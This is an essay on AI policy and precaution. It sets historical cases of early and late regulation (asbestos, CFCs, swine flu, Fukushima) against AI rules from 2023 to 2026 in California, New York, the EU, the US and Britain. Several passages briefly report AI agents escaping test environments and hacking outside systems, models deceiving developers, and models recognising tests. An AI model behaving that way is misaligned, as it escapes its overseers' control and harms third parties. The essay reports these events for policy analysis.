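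Both pairs therefore treat state capacity as a policy aim in its own right. Winter and Bullock would concentrate expertise in a few national agencies that could regulate the leading companies if necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor would spread responsibility among many regulators, local bodies and businesses, which requires competence in far more places. A RAND paper similarly takes civil defence and the preparations for terrorism made after September 2001 as models, with work for national governments, local governments and companies.

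Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that this is hard. They blame the lack of investment in resilience partly on the American government, where too many people can block a decision and procedures keep multiplying. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. A government with little capacity may therefore choose harsh measures because they are the only ones it can carry out.

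The deepest disagreement is about how quickly AI will transform society. Winter and Bullock plan for the possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual transformation, because companies, professions and laws change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If they are right, governments have time to strengthen hospitals and power grids after seeing early harms, but governments that wait will not have these defences ready in time if the transformation comes sooner.

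Their later statements allow for that possibility. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will look for early signs of such a break, while insisting that resilience "must become central". In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had produced. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate seems to conflict with that result, but both could be correct, because agents can greatly speed up human researchers' work before they can write a good paper by themselves.

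## What earlier technologies show about acting early and late

Winter and Bullock worry most about governments that are unprepared for AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about harsh measures against harms that nobody has demonstrated. Governments have made both mistakes with earlier technologies. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the successor to a 2001 volume with the same title. Most of its cases are *false negatives*, in which governments took no preventive action despite an early warning. The opposite error, a *false positive*, is a rule against something that later proves harmless.

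| Technology | Early warning | Government action | What the timing cost | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | Dust rules in 1931, full ban in 1999 | About 3,000 deaths a year by the mid-1990s | No. The diseases are mostly incurable, and old buildings still contain asbestos |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | Off the market by 1986 | Lasting damage to children's brains | Partly. Blood lead fell quickly, but lead remains in the soil |
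| Recombinant DNA (United States) | 1974 | Guidelines in 1976 | Some delayed experiments | Yes. Officials relaxed the rules within a few years |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | Treaty in 1987 | Further loss of ozone, and spending on substitutes | Yes, but the ozone layer needs decades to recover |
| Nuclear power (Japan) | Accident in 2011 | All reactors stopped within 14 months | By one estimate, over 1,360 deaths in four years | Slowly. Nine reactors had restarted by 2019 |
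| Genetically modified crops (European Union) | 1990s, disputed | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004 | Unknown | In law, yes. Farmers still grow very few |

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, less than 20 years after mining began in Canada. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. The same year, a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said that all nine of his fellow workers had died. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the story. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

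Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931, after a study found that 66% of employees with at least 20 years in the industry had asbestosis, a lung disease. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing, and officials had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and, by 1964, to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

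Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over about 35 years. A Dutch study for Greenpeace calculated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Even the earlier ban would have come too late for the rest, more than a third of the total. The Dutch government says asbestos still kills about 1,000 people a year in the Netherlands. WHO's *Total costs of mesothelioma cases in 15 European countries in one year* (2015) reports at least 6,405 cases, at a cost of about €1.7 billion.

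The delay arose partly because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so whenever researchers showed that past conditions had killed people, companies could reply that present conditions were much safer. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades. The same problem arises faster with AI, because a developer can answer evidence about an old model by pointing to the safeguards on a new one.

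Asbestos also had benefits, such as protecting buildings from fire. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. The substitutes spread slowly because producers' cartels worked against them and the low price of asbestos did not reflect the harm it caused.

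General Motors needed a petrol additive to stop its engines knocking. It could have used ethanol, but tetraethyl lead promised larger profits. In 1922 the head of the US Public Health Service asked whether General Motors had considered the health effects. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley replied that streets would probably be free of detectable lead, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid a government bureau to test the additive on animals, on terms that let the manufacturer approve the reports. In 1924 the bureau announced that the public was in no danger, one day after a fifth worker at one plant died of lead poisoning.

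Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be using leaded petrol by the time citizens and officials noticed the danger. Collingridge described this dilemma 55 years later. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that almost all the research came from industry for decades. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

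In both cases, governments had warnings but little independent evidence. Long-term health studies of asbestos workers were possible in 1906 and would have cost little compared with the harm. Better dust control would also have protected workers from cancers that nobody yet knew about. AI precautions can also protect against unknown harms. For example, a company that secures its model weights against known thieves also prevents misuse that nobody has thought of.

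### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or carry cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory. Most researchers complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, extended the moratorium and proposed ways to contain risky experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines based on these proposals.

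As experiments failed to reveal the feared dangers, NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s and eventually exempted most of the work. American regulators approved insulin made with the technique in 1982, so the early caution did not hold back useful products for long. Nobody can tell whether the rules prevented an accident. They caused some delay, but they gave researchers time to find out that most of the experiments were safe.

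Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that the scientists at Asilomar, often remembered for successfully regulating themselves, were only a small part of a longer process. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and questioned scientists about their plans. The city then adopted stricter rules than NIH's, including regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The strict rules evidently did not drive companies away, though Harvard and MIT might have attracted them under almost any rules.

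In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet shown conclusively that CFCs had caused the hole.

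The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Expert panels then reported regularly on the science and on substitutes, and governments amended the treaty until it required a complete phase-out. Poorer countries received extra time and money. The United States had a strong reason to join, because its analysts had found that cutting its CFCs would be worth far more than it cost, even if no other country cut theirs.

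Governments took 13 years to act on CFCs after the first warning. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* mentions CFCs and asbestos as dangers that governments could have acted on sooner. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

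Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before March 2011, when a tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within 14 months, the country had stopped all nuclear generation. Fossil fuels replaced it and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

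Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with those from the accident in a short summary of the study. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to eventually cause 130, for a total of 1,362. If the results for the places they studied hold for all of Japan, higher prices probably caused more deaths than that within four years.

The shutdown should be judged by the accidents it might have prevented, not the one that had already happened, so this comparison does not quite show that it was a mistake. At 1,362 deaths every four years, the shutdown would save lives overall only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about that often. Japan's reactors were surely safer than that, so on deaths alone the criticism succeeds. Air pollution from the extra fossil fuels would strengthen the case against the shutdown, but the chance that an accident would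 make a whole region uninhabitable would weaken it. The abstract of the revised study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

The evacuation, also a precaution, caused about 90% of the accident's estimated deaths. Some evacuation was probably necessary, but moving frail people in a hurry was itself dangerous. The reactor closures were also hard to reverse. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that only nine had restarted since 2015.

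Critics of precaution also blame it for the decline of nuclear power in the United States after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the decline began earlier. By September 1974, power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants by at least a year, and 14 months later they had deferred 122. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted. Safety rules probably raised building costs as well, so the effects of economics and regulation are hard to separate.

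The European Union's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops may also have caused significant losses, though these are much harder to count. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, while several member states demanded stricter rules. In 2016 a large review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from the GM crops on sale was less safe than other food. But public distrust and national bans outlasted the moratorium, and European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops.

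The largest losses from delay may have been in poorer countries. Researchers described Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children, so delaying an effective remedy for years could be very harmful. But plant breeders also had trouble developing varieties that grew well, and nobody knows how many families would have eaten the rice.

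### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume, it invited industry to submit false positives and received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner later searched more systematically, reviewing the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction and checked each one against scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies.

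A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The listed cases break down as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
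| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The four false positives were all American. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as severely as the year before. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. It also approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for well over a decade.

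The most expensive case was the swine flu programme of 1976. After 12 soldiers fell ill with a new strain and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disorder was more common among vaccinated people. They had reports of 107 cases of the disorder, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. Vaccination cost about $124 million, and lawsuits probably added another $100 million.

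The alarm was false, but the decision to vaccinate was not necessarily a bad one. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar loss, spending $224 million on it was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 6%, or 11% if the vaccine could have prevented only half the loss. Scientists at the time believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they had good reason to think the probability was higher.

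The government may still have missed a better option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although some members reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. With a faster way to deliver the vaccine, the government could have prepared for a pandemic without exposing 40 million people to the risk of a side effect.

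Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. They confirmed only four among 88 cases, but that proportion is not the error rate of precautionary rules. Their standard of proof makes a false positive very hard to confirm. They note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and eventually proved harmless, there would be 36 false positives and 28 real risks.

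Some of the risks that the review counts as real are also doubtful. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticises an earlier version of the review for treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally consider safe, but also air pollution, global warming and second-hand smoke, all of which critics had dismissed as exaggerated. The review is good evidence that people often call a rule an overreaction when it is not, but much weaker evidence that overreactions are rare.

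### Losses that leave no trace

The review could not include technologies that a rule, or the expectation of one, kept people from developing. Economists could estimate that irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year because food irradiation already existed, but they cannot make such an estimate for a medicine that nobody invented. The Hoover Institution has published the critics' argument that precaution has led to deaths by preventing such inventions.

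Hansen and Tickner reply that false positives can encourage innovation. For example, saccharin had been so cheap that it discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme led to a national system for monitoring disease. These benefits were real, but the people and money involved might have produced something better elsewhere. The European Environment Agency is right that prevention usually has visible, short-term costs, such as the price of a new filter, while the harm from inaction is spread out. But prevention can also stop a discovery from being made, and that loss is not visible.

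Famous disasters distort the record in the other direction. The European Environment Agency chose its cases on the advice of its editors and an advisory board, and its first volume has 14 of them, while about 100,000 chemicals are in commercial use. Governments have presumably ignored many warnings that turned out to be wrong, but hardly anyone writes a history of a harmless chemical that regulators left alone. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur used a better method for estimating how often warnings are right. Mazur started with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and checked decades later which had proved true. Even this sample leaves out dangers that nobody warned about.

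Knowing how often warnings were right would not be enough to decide whether governments should act on them. Suppose governments ignored 1,000 warnings, 999 of them rightly, but ignoring the last one led to 400,000 deaths, as with asbestos. They would have been right 99.9% of the time and still have lost an average of 400 lives per ignored warning. If ignoring each warning had also saved 500 lives by making useful products available sooner, ignoring them all would have been the better policy. A fair comparison needs both the lives lost and the lives saved per ignored warning, and historians usually don't have either number.

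The record is least informative about extinction. Gee and Greenberg describe a "pensioners' party fallacy" at British asbestos factories, where people cited the healthy retired workers at the annual party as proof that the work was safe, overlooking those whom asbestos had killed. Similarly, anyone looking back on history will find that humanity has survived, however large the danger was, because extinction would have left nobody to look. Survival so far is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small. History also cannot show that AI poses a risk of extinction, and most feared disasters have been far smaller than that.

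### What made early action work, and what AI has in common

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could negotiate with them and check what they produced. Asbestos was much harder to control because thousands of builders and mechanics handled it. AI resembles CFCs while a leading model is still in the laboratory, since only a few companies can afford to train one. It becomes more like asbestos once a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them. Rules on AI are therefore easiest to enforce before release.

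Substitutes reduce the burden of early action and limit the loss if the alarm proves false. Companies could replace CFCs in refrigerators, and food producers who could not irradiate meat could improve their hygiene. Most AI users could keep using the previous model, so delaying a new one by a few months would do them little harm. But the previous model would not be enough for a military that wants a lead over its rivals, or for a patient whose treatment depends on an ability that older models lack.

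The recombinant DNA rules were easy to reverse because NIH could change its own guidelines when the evidence changed. A government could end a testing requirement for AI just as quickly. The Japanese and European cases show that broader restrictions may last long after officials want to lift them, because such restrictions change public attitudes and restarting an industry takes time.

Compared with these earlier cases, AI most clearly lacks a measurable signal of danger. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and doctors could measure lead in blood, so people who disagreed about policy could look at the same number. Researchers can measure what AI models are able to do, but not how close anyone is to losing control of them. Unlike ozone measurements, tests of AI models also become less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

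The United States could benefit from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but a country that slows only its own AI companies may reduce the global danger very little. NIH also had influence over scientists who needed its grants, while the leading AI companies mostly use private money. Restraint can even encourage a rival. Around 1940, when some physicists stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers had become scarcer. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed Moscow harder to take them seriously. An AI company's rivals might similarly take a secret pause as a sign that it had found something powerful, which is a reason to announce and explain a pause.

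Even the successful responses to earlier technologies may have been too slow for AI. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the warning, and the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines took two years, with a voluntary moratorium in the meantime. If the shortest AI forecasts are right, a government that starts today and moves as fast as the NIH did would finish its rules after AI had surpassed the best human AI researchers.

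## How governments have decided on AI since 2023

Some governments started before the shortest forecasts appeared. California's legislature took up a bill on catastrophic AI risks in February 2024 and had a law in force by January 2026, about two years later, which is about as long as the NIH took. Useful questions about this decision and others like it include which benefits and risks officials weighed, how far ahead they looked, what method they used, and how they could change course later.

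### California's veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model, including a way to shut it down. A new Board of Frontier Models would also have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53* (2025).

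Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored where people would use them. He wrote that it would impose strict rules on large models even for trivial tasks, though small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security and hold back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

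Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted the rules to be based on an analysis of where AI's abilities were heading. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also warned that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments.

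In his veto message, Newsom mentioned benefits and risks but gave no figures for either and no period over which to compare them. He asked three academics to lead a study, so the veto was more than simple inaction. But he never specified what finding would justify a law, so it was not a fully deliberate decision to wait.

### The expert report of June 2025

The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared nine months later. It recommended that companies disclose more, that outsiders test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm, an approach it called "trust but verify". It also recommended that legislators be able to replace a threshold, including the quantity it measures, when it stops working. The report neither supported nor opposed any particular bill.

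The California report's main contribution was to broaden what counts as evidence. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write it, had led the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, but the report accepts historical cases, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The report leaves open how likely AI's worst risks are, but argues that inaction would be extremely harmful if the most worried experts are right.

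One of its historical cases is the early internet. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and these were much harder to fix once the internet became commercial.

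Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from computer worms, which they see as proof that a society can adapt after the damage starts. Both accounts are partly right. People did learn to live with an insecure internet, but Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs consumers 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year. They also recognise that the same early design choices made the internet enormously useful. The case shows that early choices last, but without an estimate of what tighter security would have sacrificed, it doesn't show that stricter choices would have been better.

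The report's other main cases are tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies hid what they knew. It also gives short examples of rules that worked, such as seat belt laws and building codes. A false alarm like the swine flu programme would have been a useful addition, because California's policymakers also needed to know how a precaution can go wrong.

The evidence changed between the group's draft in March 2025 and its final version in June. In that time, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model as a precaution. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. California therefore learned something by waiting, though much of the new evidence came from the companies' own tests, which the state could not check.

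### SB 53 and the incidents it missed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with the benefits of AI for medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, then lists the risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

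SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as the vetoed SB 1047, although Newsom had objected to regulating models by size. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their precautions and follow their own description. As Casper and colleagues argue, a crude threshold does less harm in a law of this kind, so Newsom's two decisions are more consistent than they seem.

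Industry opposition also shaped the result. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the amendments they made "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
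- They raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and advise the legislature. Changing them would require a new law, so the state has no quick way to act on a review. SB 53 does let companies follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of its own, if the state finds them at least as strict.

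Another amendment, which turned out to matter more, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that clearly raises the risk of one.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener called this a mistake. SB 1047 probably would have applied, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that made serious harm more likely. Near misses are the most valuable incidents to report because they give warning while the damage is still small, but the amendment excluded many of them.

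In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma because it produces information that can guide later rules. They accept that California still needs stronger outside testing, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates its own development. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to both reports, now works at Anthropic.

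### California changes course

In September 2026, soon after the incidents, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on September 18. Its preamble cites people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the "kill switch" Newsom had vetoed two years before.

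In California, officials and four outside experts delivered recommendations on AI safety in two months; the first report took nine. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

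These are still only recommendations, but bills have followed. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that lawmakers wanted to revisit SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. On December 7 they introduced several proposals, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model to develop better ones. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

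SB 27 would put into law several of the speed limits that Amodei and the AI Futures Project have suggested, and let the government adjust them over time. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, but Mowshowitz now thinks the danger from AI is urgent enough to accept that risk. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills.

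### New York and Illinois

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), though each state has corrected a different weakness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. Companies can already register with the state.

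Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, restored the audits that California dropped. It too takes effect at the start of 2027, and it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. At the recent pace, the tasks that AI can complete will be about 30 times longer in January 2028 than when the law was signed, so auditors will examine very different systems from the ones legislators had in mind.

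States can learn from the differences between their laws. If New York's shorter deadline produces better reports, the other states can copy it. But companies have to comply with every version, and comparing three laws this similar will show little about whether stricter or looser rules would work better.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union came closest to using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission compared several options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system selling for about €170,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500.

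These costs come to about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission did not put a figure on the harm that the rules would prevent, so it had only half of what the break-even rule requires. If a failure would do €1 million of damage, for example, the rules would have to lower its probability by about 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points to pay for themselves. Officials could study whether the rules would lower it that much for hiring tools, which are already in use.

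The assessment was of little help with the most powerful models, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose AI during negotiations after the Commission had finished the estimates. The Commission can change the computing threshold in these rules without a new law. California removed a similar option from SB 53.

The EU phased in the AI Act so that companies and regulators could prepare. The act came into force in August 2024, its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Regulation 2026/1744 then changed the schedule for several of the high-risk duties.

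The postponement has more than one explanation. American pressure was strong, and Kraus notes that Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. The Commission's original proposal for the delay, from November 2025, tied the start date to the regulator's readiness rather than to the danger. The duties would have started a fixed time after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were.

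The EU delayed rules that protect people from present harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, but kept its rules on the most powerful models on schedule, so it did not simply put near-term benefits ahead of long-term risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (The Next Web, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with California's $1 million.

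The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). If they are right, the EU has made a mistake like California's, because its law applies mainly to models on sale, while the first serious incidents happened during development.

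### The US government, from executive order to voluntary accord

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed federal agencies to act on AI safety, security, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new order called for a plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to AI development. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 actions.

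The new president weighed the same considerations differently, with more emphasis on growth and competition with China. The evidence does not explain this reversal, since Bommasani and colleagues found growing signs in the same period that models could help novices make weapons. Executive orders are easy to undo, so they suit experiments but are a weak basis for precautions that need several years to work.

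The Action Plan did address some risks, but Kraus quotes its statement that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". That is a respectable argument for waiting, but it would be stronger if the plan had also explained how officials would know when the early stage was over.

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the event, the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

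The accord at first had no deadlines. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

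This is much faster than legislation. The companies will have hired auditors about three months after signing, while the audits in Illinois begin in 2028. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, the companies write their own standards, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The White House is considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the government gets to see the first audits, they could help it decide.

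### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Attending countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced systems. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

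British policy at home moved in the same direction. The government had put £100 million into the task force that became the AI Security Institute. But it kept delaying an AI bill and published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in the meantime, as Kraus describes. Existing regulators, such as those for medicine and finance, still apply their own rules to AI. Britain therefore became unusually well equipped to test models, but it gave no one clear power to act on the results.

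In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will promote it in 2027 as president of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

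*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham expects to agree on international principles before introducing a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A reason for this order is that a national law cannot control models that companies build elsewhere, but it also makes Britain's law wait for an agreement that other governments can delay.

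The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, illustrates the difficulty. Down To Earth's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report* explains that the treaty lets each country choose between applying it to all private companies and addressing only the risks of particular activities. Negotiators can often get more countries to sign by requiring less of them. Independent checks would be the hardest part of the compact to agree on and probably the most useful.

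### China's plans for an AI law

Down To Earth contrasts the American reluctance to intervene in business with China's "command-and-control" model, in which the state sets and enforces strict standards. China has had binding rules on public chatbots since 2023. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026).

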